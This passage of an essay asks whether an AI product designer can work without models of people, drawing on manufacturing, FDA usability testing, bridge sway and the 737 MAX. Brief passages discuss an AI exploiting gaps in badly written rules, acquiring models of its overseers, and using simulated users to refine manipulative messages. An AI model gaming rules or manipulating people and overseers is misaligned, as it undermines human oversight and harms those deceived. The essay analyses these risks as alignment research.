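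As with drivers' reaction times, somebody had to decide whom the lifting limit should protect. *Evaluation of Lifting Tasks* describes the limit as a load suitable for 90% of adults, including 99% of men and 75% of women. Setting a limit that is too heavy for a quarter of women is a decision about fairness and cost as well as back injuries.

### A rule with no worker in it

Some manufacturing rules contain no information about people. A 3D printer builds an object in layers from the bottom up, and each new layer needs something underneath it. If a surface leans out too far, the printer has to build a temporary support, which uses material and which somebody has to remove. *Overhang penalization in additive manufacturing via phase field structural topology optimization* (2021) defines the overhang angle α as the angle between the base plate and the surface. The surface supports itself if α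 is greater than a critical angle ψ, often about 45 degrees.

This matters in topology optimisation, in which a program decides where in a given space to put material so that the structure is as stiff as possible for its weight. If n is the direction in which a surface faces and b is the direction in which the printer builds, both of length 1, the rule is

−n·b ≤ cos ψ

A flat ceiling faces straight down, so the left side is 1 and it breaks the rule. A vertical wall gives 0 and passes. The program can calculate n from how the material's density changes from point to point, so it can apply the rule everywhere in the design without any information about what the object is. *Topology Optimization for Multi-Axis Additive Manufacturing Considering Overhang and Anisotropy* (2025) extends this to printers that change the build direction between stages.

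The rule usually makes a design somewhat less stiff. *Self-supporting Topology Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2017) compares versions of a beam by their compliance, which measures how much they give under load. Angles of 30, 45 and 60 degrees raised compliance to 107%, 101% and 134% of the reference value. The 30-degree beam was worse than the 45-degree one, even though the looser rule ought to allow better designs. This may be because programs of this kind can settle on a design that is better than similar ones but not the best possible.

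A design can satisfy a purely geometric rule and still not be what engineers want. *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation* (2022) warns that the overhang limit can produce triangular pieces that hang in mid-air. Every surface of such a piece has an acceptable slope, but nothing holds it up. A program can exploit this kind of gap between a badly written rule and its purpose without knowing anything about people, though that ignorance does make it worse at exploiting people.

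### Replacing the workers with robots

An unattended, or "lights-out", factory needs no table of human handling times, because a robot's data sheet lists its reach, grip and speed.

Designs for human and machine assembly differ less than one might expect, because many improvements help both. Whitney notes that people can easily turn an assembly over or spot a bad part at a glance, while machines are better at picking up very small parts. But he recommends two changes for human assembly that also help machines. Fraunhofer IPA's *Design for Assembly* describes how this German research institute made the same changes when it helped FERTIG Motors prepare an electric motor for automated assembly. The engineers merged some parts of the rotor and made the sliding bushings fully symmetrical, so that a machine could separate them automatically. Whitney also repeats a joke that the ideal product can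 be "assembled one-handed by a blind person wearing a boxing glove". Such a product would also suit a cheap robot, which has similar limitations.

Boothroyd found in 1987 that automation becomes harder to justify as a design improves, presumably because there is less labour left to save. An AI that designs well would therefore weaken the economic case for replacing the workers it isn't supposed to model. Cheaper robots may have changed this since then.

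Robots also leave the repair work to people. A technician who changes a worn bearing has to see it, reach it with a spanner and lift it out, and the product's owner may need someone to do the same in a field ten years later. In an unattended factory, people come in mainly when something has gone wrong, so the remaining human work is irregular and nobody has a table of times for it. Engineers can allow for much of this work with constants, such as a minimum gap for a gloved hand or the NIOSH limit for anything a technician must lift. They can also reduce it by preventing jams, which happen most often in the tracks that feed parts to a machine. Whitney cites a maxim from the Japanese manufacturer Denso that perfect parts don't jam.

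### Suppliers

A factory also depends on other companies for its materials, components and tools. Whitney cites informal estimates by Ford and General Motors that each part of a product requires 1,000 to 1,800 parts of manufacturing equipment. Even a small design change can therefore create work for a long chain of firms.

Ordinary statistics often cover this well enough. Whitney reproduces a formula by Fagade and Kazmer for the time it takes to get a mould for a plastic part:

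weeks = 13 + 0.000055 × size + 0.007 × number of dimensions

with the size in cubic centimetres. A part of 1,000 cm³ with 100 dimensions on its drawing takes 13 + 0.055 + 0.7 ≈ 13.8 weeks. Almost all of this is the constant, which must include things like the toolmaker's other orders and working hours. A designing AI can use the formula without knowing any of that, and can avoid the delay by choosing a standard component that needs no new mould. Substitution is mostly a technical matter too. If one alloy runs out, whether another will do depends on strength and corrosion, and the AI can work that out from materials data.

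Price lists and stock forecasts are not enough when the design itself changes what suppliers do. Suppose a 1% rise in the price of a metal brings only 0.5% more of it onto the market. A popular design that adds 10% to world demand will then raise the price by about 20% if other buyers don't cut back. The AI can allow for this with one more statistic, how much supply responds to price, provided suppliers respond roughly as they did before.

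A single supplier is a harder case because it can exploit the buyer's dependence on it. Suppose several firms sell a sensor for $10, and the AI chooses a slightly better one that only one firm makes, also for $10. The company plans to sell 100,000 units, and changing the design later would cost it $2 million, or $20 a unit. Once production has begun, the supplier can raise the price to almost $30 before a redesign becomes worthwhile. The price list shows $10 for both sensors, so spotting the danger requires a model of how the supplier makes decisions. That model can be very simple, since it only has to represent a firm that prefers more money to less, and it would be of little help in deceiving an inspector.

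An AI designer needs a richer model to predict what governments will do. It can check a design against current export rules mostly by looking them up, but future rules depend on what governments want and how they see one another. In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and an AI could not have predicted this from the previous year's price lists. To predict such decisions, it would need to understand how officials think about rivals and leverage. If one of those governments also regulated the AI, the AI's model of that government's officials would be an overseer model, and working on a supply problem would have led it to the knowledge that the restriction was meant to keep out.

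A company's buyers can avoid most of this with a blunt rule, such as requiring two independent suppliers in different countries for every component and forbidding any design that would use more than a small share of the world's output of a material. The AI then needs only a table of who makes what, and where. The rule will sometimes exclude the best component, and it fails if both suppliers turn out to depend on the same mine. It is also much easier to follow for an AI that designs one firm's pumps than for one whose designs a whole industry adopts. The more widely an AI's designs are used, the more often they will reach the limit on materials, and the more the AI will need to know about suppliers besides their prices.

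### What AI systems get wrong

Recent tests of AI on manufacturing show whether it is weakest in geometry, knowledge of processes, or the practical know-how that machinists rarely write down. If it did poorly because it didn't understand people, that would be evidence that the task requires models of humans.

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, 2025) attributed the models' failures mainly to poor physical reasoning and a lack of know-how. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had machined prototype rocket parts, asked leading models to plan how to make a small brass part on a mill and a lathe. Most could not describe the part correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt out of four, but its plans were still bad. It overlooked the risk that such a thin part would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool, and it proposed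 to clamp the part by the end it then had to drill. A standard solution is to start with a much thicker bar and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the remaining metal supports the part. Mentors teach this although it contradicts the usual textbook advice. The test was informal and used a single part, and newer models have replaced all the ones he tried.

Larger tests found different weaknesses. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) used simulations to check models' designs in several branches of engineering, and even the best models did only modestly well. On *BenchCAD* (2026), a collection of 17,900 programs that draw industrial parts from 106 families, models had trouble with geometry. They missed small details and struggled to edit a part without spoiling it. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) reports that general-purpose models score close to zero on products with several parts, and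 attributes this partly to public design data, which consist mostly of single parts. The paper presents a specialised model, so its developers had a reason to stress the failings of general ones. By contrast, *FORGE*, which tested 18 models on checking workpieces, surfaces and assemblies, found that they were limited more by a lack of manufacturing knowledge than by their ability to see. The findings probably differ because drawing a part requires more geometry than recognising one.

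The most informative test for an AI without human models is *MillBill* (2026), which presents a system that turns a part's computer model into instructions for a milling machine. A language model chooses operations and tools, and conventional software works out the cutter's path, simulates the cut and reports any errors. The system's developers tested it on 100 parts against language models that had to write all the geometry themselves, and measured how much of each finished surface came within 0.1 mm of the design.

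| System | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model | 97.4% |
| MillBill with no language model | 97.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B by itself | 7.9% |

Qwen by itself did worse than leaving the metal uncut, which would have scored 10.6%, and it produced a scorable program for only 82 of the parts. The two leading models mainly made geometric errors, when they had to turn the part on its side or allow for the size of the tool. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them because each had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator. At a tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead.

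The 97.0% that MillBill achieved without its language model is the most important figure for judging whether an AI designer needs a model of people. That version has only geometric algorithms, a network trained to recognise shapes, a physical model of cutting and a standard order of operations taken from shop practice. None of these represents a person, yet it did almost as well as the full system and better than both leading models. This is good evidence that an AI can plan the machining of ordinary parts without understanding people.

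The simulation leaves out clamping, bending and vibration, so it doesn't test the know-how that Karvonen's models lacked. A program could score perfectly and still ruin the part in a real workshop. Karvonen thinks this knowledge is hard for an AI to acquire because machinists learn it from mentors and from expensive mistakes, which in his case cost thousands of dollars.

But knowledge can be unwritten without being about people. The trick with the thicker bar is a fact about brass that machinists know but haven't written down. An AI could learn it from them or by trial and error, without needing to know what a machinist wants or believes.

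For human assembly, developers currently do use a system that contains knowledge about people. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) describes software that works out assembly steps from the shapes of the parts. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also interprets images, names each part, chooses the tool and assesses how easy the design is to assemble. Assessing ease of assembly is close to the question that divided the students with their pens. A model trained on human writing is a convenient way to answer it, but the handling tables and the averaging trick suggest that a designer could get a rough answer without one.

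## Designs that people can use without error

A factory can choose and train the people who assemble its products, but it has much less control over the people who use them. A hospital pump may be set by a specialist in a quiet room or by a tired nurse in a moving ambulance, and in both cases a wrong number can kill the patient. An AI designer that had to foresee such mistakes would need to know more about people than facts about assembly work, such as how quickly a worker can pick up a screw.

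### What usability means

The usual definition of usability comes from ISO 9241-11, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Userfocus' *ISO 9241-11:1998 Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* quotes the original wording, which defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly specified users can reach specified goals with a product in "a specified context of use". The current edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), treats usability as an outcome of use. It includes accuracy and completeness in effectiveness, and time, human effort, money and materials in efficiency.

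No property of a product alone can make it usable, because usability also depends on the users, their goals and the context. Suppose a pump calculates a dose from the patient's weight and accepts only kilograms, but the screen does not make this obvious. An American nurse who thinks in pounds enters 154 for a patient who weighs 70 kg, and the patient gets 2.2 times the right dose. A nurse in a country that uses only kilograms enters 70 on an identical pump, and the patient gets the right dose.

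Strength also depends on something outside the object, since a beam is strong enough only for a certain load. An engineer can state that load in newtons and use an equation to calculate the stress in the beam, but no equation gives the chance that a new nurse on a noisy ward at four in the morning will press the wrong key.

### How manufacturers find use errors

Makers of medical devices have the most developed procedure for this. Its main documents are IEC 62366-1, an international standard, and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision brought the terminology closer to current standards but did not change the core expectations. The previous edition, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical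 Devices* (2016), therefore still shows how the process works.

The manufacturer first writes down who will use the device, for what, and where. IEC 62366-1 calls this the use specification. The FDA wants it to cover users' strength, eyesight, memory, literacy, emotional state and willingness to learn, among other things. People with diabetes, for example, may have damaged eyesight or numb fingers because of the disease the device is meant to treat. Users also include the people who install, clean, repair and dispose of the device.

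Next, the manufacturer breaks the use of the device into tasks. Measuring blood sugar with a hand-held meter involves seven, from inserting a test strip to deciding what to do about the result. For each task, analysts ask what a user might do wrong and what harm could follow. IEC 62366-1 calls dangerous sequences of tasks hazard-related use scenarios. The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm.

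Engineers normally rank risks by probability as well as severity. For use errors, the FDA recommends relying on severity, because their probability is very hard to determine and many come to light only when somebody watches people use the device. Users still surprise the analysts who assess these risks, even though those analysts are human, have excellent human models and have spent their careers studying users.

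Manufacturers therefore run formative tests during development, often with crude mock-ups, and the designers change the device after each one. Participants may think aloud as they work. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA adopted a definition in August under which these tests explore the interface's strengths, weaknesses and any unanticipated use errors.

The last test, which IEC 62366-1 calls summative evaluation and the FDA calls human factors validation, uses the final design and covers every critical task. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. They should live in the United States, because language, units and clinical practice differ elsewhere, and they should not work for the manufacturer. They get the same training as real users, then wait at least about an hour so that they forget some of it. Nobody helps them during the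 test, and they may no longer think aloud, because people don't do that on a ward. The testers watch first and ask questions afterwards, since some participants make several errors without noticing any.

In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. The testers can't tell why. In interviews, the three say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who got it right say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and the error disappears.

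The second test is compulsory in practice. A manufacturer that finds a serious error cannot simply promise a clearer manual or more training, because the FDA wants data showing that the change works. It doesn't trust designers to predict how people will behave, even when the designers have just watched those people and asked them what went wrong. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to design things without modeling people. If nobody's predictions are good enough to rely on, an AI that makes none is at less of a disadvantage than it seems, because tests provide much of the information that a model of people would otherwise have to supply.

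Some errors can be prevented without measuring them. In its sample analyses, the FDA asks for another user test after almost every fix, but not after one made to a dialysis machine. Users had swapped the containers of fresh and used fluid because all the connectors were identical, and giving the two fluids different connectors makes the wrong connection impossible. An AI could apply the same remedy throughout a machine without knowing why people confuse the fluids, as long as it knew from chemistry and medicine which ones must never mix.

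A better model of users would not remove every error either. In another of the FDA's examples, several participants prick their fingers without disinfecting them first. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but explain that "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept the remaining risk, since a different interface probably wouldn't change the participants' minds.

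### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient's body at a rate someone has programmed. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) reported about 56,000 adverse events and 87 recalls between 2005 and 2009. Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious class. The adverse events included more than 500 deaths, according to the FDA's press release at the time. The agency acknowledged that users sometimes make mistakes, but attributed many of the events to poor design, which either caused the problem directly or led a user into error. The most common problems were defective software, confusing interfaces, and mechanical or electrical failures.

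FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes two faults that require different kinds of knowledge from a designer. In a fault called key bounce, the user enters a rate of 10 ml an hour and the pump registers 100. An AI that knew only electronics and software could find and fix this fault. On another pump, the screen warns that the syringe doesn't hold enough for the programmed dose and tells the user to press "confirm", without making clear whether this confirms the warning or the settings. The software works as its programmers intended, but a user may misunderstand the message, and nobody can find that fault by examining the circuit.

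Other faults are partly physical. On some pumps the "Start Infusion" key is next to the "Power" key, so a nurse trying to start the treatment may switch the pump off. An AI could avoid this if it had a rule to separate keys with opposite effects. False alarms are harder to deal with, because they make staff pay less attention to real ones. An AI could calculate how often a sensor will give a false alarm using only physics and statistics, but it would need information about nurses to decide how many false alarms are too many.

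FDA's *TPLC*, a database of device records, lists about 1.38 million reports for one category of infusion pump from 2021 to May 2026. About half of them, 712,314, mention a crack, and only 2,114 are coded as a problem with using the device. That low count may not mean that use errors are unimportant.

These numbers are a poor guide to harm, though. The database has 888,020 reports for 2022 and only 57,730 for 2024, so a few large batches probably dominate the total. About half of all reports record no effect on a patient. The codes also describe what happened more than why. An overdose may appear as "over-infusion" whether the pump or the nurse got the rate wrong. Even a crack can result from a user's mistake. The FDA shows a pump door that cracked at the hinge because somebody had put the tubing in slightly out of line.

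### How many people to test

Testing can take the place of prediction only if the test is likely to reveal the errors. Suppose that each participant has a probability p of running into a certain problem. The chance that one participant misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n participants all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of showing a problem that affects one user in ten, but only a 14% chance of showing one that affects one in a hundred. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer problem would take 299 participants.

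The FDA is sceptical of this formula, which assumes that p is fixed and known, that every participant is equally likely to meet each problem, and that meeting one problem does not affect the chance of meeting another. The FDA says none of these assumptions holds in real tests. People differ in skill and experience, and nobody knows p for an undiscovered problem.

Differences between users are less of a problem if the participants are a random sample, because p can then stand for the average over all users. But the test can miss errors if the sample leaves out a group of users. If only people with poor eyesight misread a display, a test on people with good eyesight will not reveal the problem, whether it has 15 participants or 15,000.

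Differences between problems are harder to handle, because putting an average p into the formula overstates the share of problems a test will find. Suppose that half the problems in a device each affect 19% of users and the other half each affect 1%. The average is 10%, and the formula then gives 79% as the share of problems that 15 participants will find. They will actually find about 96% of the common problems and 14% of the rare ones, or 55% overall.

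The FDA bases its minimum of 15 test participants on an experiment. Faulkner (2003) had 60 people use a piece of software, then drew 100 samples of those people at each of several sample sizes to see what share of the known problems each sample had found.

| Participants | Formula, p = 0.1 | Formula, p = 0.01 | Faulkner, average sample | Faulkner, worst sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 86% | 55% |
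| 10 | 65% | 10% | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 99% | 97% |

The problems in Faulkner's study were evidently common ones. Her average for five people corresponds to a p of about 0.32, for which the formula predicts that 15 people will find 99.7% of the problems. They found 97%, as one would expect if some problems were rarer than others. Her percentages also cover only problems that at least one of the 60 people met, so they exclude any rarer ones.

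Rare errors matter for infusion pumps because so many pumps are in use. American hospitals and other healthcare facilities had over two million in 2006, according to one estimate cited by the FDA. If staff programmed each pump once a day and made a certain error once in 10,000 times, they would make over 200 such errors a day. A test in which 15 participants each program the pump once would have a 0.15% chance of revealing the error.

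Manufacturers get round this by staging the dangerous situation, for instance by making two alarms go off while somebody interrupts the nurse. This raises p from almost zero to a level that a test with 15 people can detect. But somebody has to think of the situation first, which takes knowledge of wards and the people who work there, and the FDA warns that infrequent but hazardous situations can be difficult to identify. Testing therefore replaces the part of a human model that predicts how often people will go wrong, but much of the part used to choose which situations to test is still needed. Human specialists can supply that part, since they already run the tests.

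The specialists would also have to decide what to tell the AI about the results. Some results are behavioural statistics, such as that 6 of 15 participants failed to find a control. Others are explanations from interviews, such as that a user pressed "Enter" because he believed it would start the treatment. A large collection of such explanations would be good material for building a decision model. The specialists could give the AI only a new requirement, such as a single button that starts the treatment, but the AI would then learn less from each failure and might repeat it in a form that the requirement didn't cover.

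The biggest drawback of testing with real users instead of a model of them is that it is slow. A pump with three groups of users needs at least 45 participants for its final test. A human design team can manage that because it will test only a handful of designs. An AI that generated 1,000 different interfaces would need 45,000 participants to test them all the same way. Real users can therefore replace a model of users only if something else has already narrowed down the designs.

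### Simulated users

Researchers have begun to narrow down designs with language models that play the part of users. *UXAgent* (Lu et al., 2025) describes a system that creates thousands of simulated users with different backgrounds and has them operate a real website through a browser. Researchers can use it to try out a study before recruiting real participants. They get recordings and counts of the simulated users' actions, and can interview a simulated user about what it was doing. Five user research specialists who evaluated the system praised the idea but had concerns about where such studies might lead.

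Their opinions don't show that simulated users behave like real ones. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested this on records of 31,865 online shopping sessions by asking language models to predict each shopper's next action. With prompting alone, the models were right 11.86% of the time. A small model trained further on real shoppers' clicks reached 17.26%. Predicting an exact click is a strict test, because a shopper can do many reasonable things at any moment. Still, a simulated user that differs from the real one this often could easily miss an error that real people make, or make one that no human would.

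Centaur is a more general attempt, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025). It is an open language model trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also remained accurate after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

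Critics doubt that Centaur simulates human thinking. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions of several tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. In some tasks, Centaur still did well at predicting the answers people had given under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied more on statistical patterns in the transcripts than on understanding the task. This is a serious weakness in a usability test, where the designer wants to know how people will respond to a screen they have never seen.

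These results give mixed support to the idea of an AI designer that is ignorant of people. Simulated users are not accurate enough to replace real ones, so manufacturers will need human participants for some time whether or not their AI models people. But when researchers make usability the target, they use a system that represents people as agents with goals and beliefs, and training it on records of human behaviour improves it. A company that scored its designing AI on predicted ease of use would therefore be rewarding it for acquiring a decision model.

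A model of users that is too inaccurate to use for approving a pump may still be good enough to help with deception. A designer has to get nearly every user right, including those with numb fingers, while a manipulator needs only one message that works on one person and can first try thousands of messages on a simulated audience.

The simulated users could be a separate program that the designing AI never sees. It would rank the candidate interfaces, and human participants would then test the top few. This arrangement keeps the decision model out of the designing AI, but Kumar and Garrabrant's rule against help from systems that model humans would forbid it. Each ranking would also give the designer a little information about people.

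### Parts without a user interface

One reply is that an engineering AI could leave interfaces alone and design the parts that users never see. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a briefing for manufacturers, compares two changes to an implanted infusion pump. A larger reservoir requires no new results from user tests, because the doctor still programs the pump the same way. Replacing the doctor's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen requires a full report and a new test.

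How much of a product the reply covers depends on what counts as the interface. The FDA includes everything that a user sees, hears or touches, such as the packaging, the connectors, the shape of the case and anything that somebody has to clean. By this definition, a pump's case has an interface, but its motor, gears, circuit boards and battery cells have none of their own. That probably leaves most of the pump's parts to an AI that knows nothing about users.

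The fault reports allow a rougher estimate. In the FDA's figures for 2021 to 2026, the listed codes that concern displays, alarms, audible prompts or use appear in no more than about 11% of the reports. Most of the others concern problems such as cracks, corrosion and faulty sensors, which an AI could work on with a knowledge of materials and electronics. The estimate is limited because the figures count faults rather than injuries. For an alloy or a catalyst, the share of faults that an AI could work on without knowing about people would be close to 100%.

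Hidden parts can still affect users. In one of the FDA's examples, a patient comes back from a walk and forgets to plug the pump in. The alarm is too quiet for anyone to notice, and the pump stops when the battery runs out. A longer-lasting battery would make this less likely, and designing one is a chemistry problem. Somebody who knows that patients forget has to decide how many hours the battery should last, but the AI designing it needs only that number.

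## Safety margins and foreseeable misuse

The larger pump battery is a safety margin. Patients forget to recharge their pumps for different lengths of time, and a larger battery protects more of them without anyone predicting what a particular patient will do. If margins can replace knowledge about people, an AI designer could do without that knowledge and make everything somewhat stronger, bigger or slower instead.

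### How a margin replaces knowledge

The simplest measure of a margin is the factor of safety, which is a structure's strength divided by the load that engineers expect it to carry. A viewing platform that can hold 10 tonnes and usually holds 5 has a factor of safety of 2. This ratio ignores how much the strength and the load vary. The reliability index includes the variation:

β = (μR − μS)/√(σR² + σS²)

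Here R is the strength, S is the load, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean. The platform fails when R − S falls below zero, and β is the number of standard deviations between the mean of R − S and zero. If strength and load are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance of failure is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

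Suppose both standard deviations are 1 tonne. Then β = 5/√2 ≈ 3.5, and the chance of failure is about 2 in 10,000. If visitors behave less predictably and the standard deviation of the load rises to 2 tonnes, β falls to 5/√5 ≈ 2.2 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 80. The factor of safety is still 2, but the platform is about 60 times as likely to fail.

Raising the mean strength by 29%, to 12.9 tonnes, would bring β back to 3.5. The added strength makes up for knowing less about the visitors, but it requires more steel. An AI can make this adjustment even if it knows only the mean and standard deviation of the load.

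The weight of a crowd doesn't follow a bell curve very well, though. Differences between individuals hardly affect the total. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) models pedestrians with a mean weight of 76.9 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg. Five hundred such people weigh about 38.5 tonnes, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 tonnes. The number of people varies far more, because they tend to come at the same time. The paper lists bridges that swayed under crowds, including one in Istanbul that 100,000 people crossed on its opening day in 1973, one in Chester filled with spectators at a rowing regatta, and the Brooklyn Bridge during the blackout of 2003. Nobody would have foreseen these crowds from records of ordinary days.

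An engineer can avoid predicting crowds by designing for a full deck, since only so many people fit on a square metre. That limit is a fixed fact about people, and it holds whatever their reason for being there.

### The Millennium Bridge

A full deck is the worst case only if the bridge's movement doesn't change how the people on it push. London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. According to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, more than 100,000 people came to cross it that day, with up to 2,000 on it at once, and it moved sideways so much that they struggled to keep their balance. It closed two days later. ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades* reports sideways movement of up to 7 cm, about once a second.

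The bridge was strong enough to carry the crowd. But engineers had paid little attention to the sideways force of footsteps, about a tenth of the vertical force, because they expected the pushes of people walking out of step to cancel. On a swaying deck they don't cancel, because people change how they walk to keep their balance. The load then depends on how the structure moves, so the calculation of β no longer applies, since it treats strength and load as independent.

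Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, tested it with walkers. Pat Dallard and his colleagues at Arup found that each walker pushed the deck sideways with a force of roughly 300 newtons for each metre per second of the deck's sideways speed. This force acts in the direction the deck is already moving, so it cancels some of the damping that makes the bridge's vibrations die away.

The damping of a span is 4πζfM, where f is the frequency of the sway, M is the mass that takes part in it, and ζ is the damping ratio, the standard measure of how quickly a vibration dies away. If walkers spread out evenly along the span, each cancels k/2 on average, because the deck hardly moves near its ends. The sway therefore starts to grow when the number of walkers exceeds

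N = 8πζfM/k

Belykh and colleagues based their simulations on Arup's tests and used a mass of 113,000 kg, a frequency of 1.035 Hz and a damping ratio that works out at about 2%. With these values the formula gives 195 people. An earlier article by Belykh puts the actual onset at about 165, so the formula is roughly right. The onset was also abrupt, so a trial crossing by 100 people would have shown almost nothing wrong.

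For years the usual explanation for the swaying was that the walkers fell into step with one another. In *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005) found two steady states in their model, one where the bridge is still and people walk out of step, and another where the bridge sways and many of them, though not all, keep time with it. They calculated the critical crowd size from the point where the swaying state appears.

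Belykh and colleagues argue that this explanation confuses cause and effect. Two people might put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing left and the other right with equal force. If the deck then moves left, one leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other leans further and pushes more. The net sideways force acts in the direction the deck is moving, even though neither person has changed pace.

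Both the simulations and field evidence support this account. In the simulations, the sway grew even when walkers could not adjust the timing of their steps, and it still came before synchronisation when they synchronised easily. The most definitive study of footsteps on a swaying bridge estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with it. Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge swayed in two ways at once, neither of which matched the average walking pace.

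If synchronised walking makes bridges sway, a bridge with a natural frequency of 0.4 Hz looks safe, because people would have to walk at less than half their normal pace to match it. Belykh and colleagues' models show that a crowd could still make it sway. A designer with the wrong theory of how people behave might leave out dampers that a designer who had only measured the forces would include.

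Designers could have prevented the bridge's sway with behavioural statistics alone, namely the average force that walkers exert at each frequency and speed of the deck. Belykh and colleagues model how people keep their balance, but their simulated walker is a rigid leg with a rule for where to put the next foot, and it has no beliefs or plans. The walker added energy to the sway when the rule used speed relative to the ground, and removed energy when it used speed relative to the deck.

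A 1993 article had already described the same effect on a Japanese bridge, and Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, called the phenomenon documented but not well known. An AI that had read every bridge journal might have noticed what human engineers missed, without understanding anything about minds. But a developer who wanted to keep the AI ignorant of people might have removed the 1993 article from its training data because the article is about how pedestrians behave.

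### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike pedestrians on a bridge, who only add load, pilots help keep an aeroplane safe. A safety analysis of an aeroplane therefore has to include some prediction of what the pilots will do when something breaks.

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed near Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor could trigger it. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later. On the Indonesian flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces part of the problem to Boeing's predictions about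 pilots.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. In line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with normal control movements, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway tail. This assumption was wrong, but it led Boeing to classify the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and allows less reliable hardware and software.

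Boeing tested the prediction on pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the tail move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls become heavier, and tell that the nose was dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in the real flights also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of the two aeroplanes that crashed, and the crew that had landed the Indonesian one safely the day before, responded in different ways, none of which matched what Boeing had assumed.

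Boeing effectively treated a pilot's response as a fixed quantity, like the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow for a driver's reaction. This assumption failed because a pilot who hears several alarms has to work out what has gone wrong, and his response depends on what he concludes. A designer would need a model of how pilots make decisions to predict that response without a test, but could measure it with a simulator, a representative group of pilots and a complete list of the alarms.

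Wiring and software determine which alarms a failure sets off. An AI that knew nothing about pilots could therefore have traced every warning that one bad sensor would cause, and human specialists could then have run the test. The AI would need only a rule that every simulated failure must include all its alarms. The NTSB recommended something similar when it asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider how every possible alert would affect pilots' recognition and response. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

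### What the rules now require

The FAA has since revised its guidance. It published a draft, *System Design and Analysis* (2022), with proposed changes to the system safety rule, and the final version is *AC 25.1309-1B*. If a safety analysis relies on the crew's response, the manufacturer should now verify that the aeroplane gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to do what is necessary in time. The manufacturer should also consult pilots, human factors specialists and others, and consider what happens if the crew do the wrong thing or do nothing.

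In a proposal reported by FlightGlobal, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency acknowledges that crews may not behave as manufacturers assumed during certification. A certification memorandum summarised in IFAirworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* gives a structured method for checking these assumptions.

Manufacturers have also worked on the problem through the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). GAMA (2023) made 15 recommendations on subjects such as pilots' response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) went to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* sets out how to choose the pilots, because existing guidance lacks detailed criteria. If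 a manufacturer uses its own test pilots in a simulator test, the results reveal little about airline crews.

The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of flight crew errors. If specialists judge that a crew can recognise a failure and deal with it without excessive workload, the manufacturer may still treat the correct response as certain in its analysis. Otherwise it has to change the task or the system.

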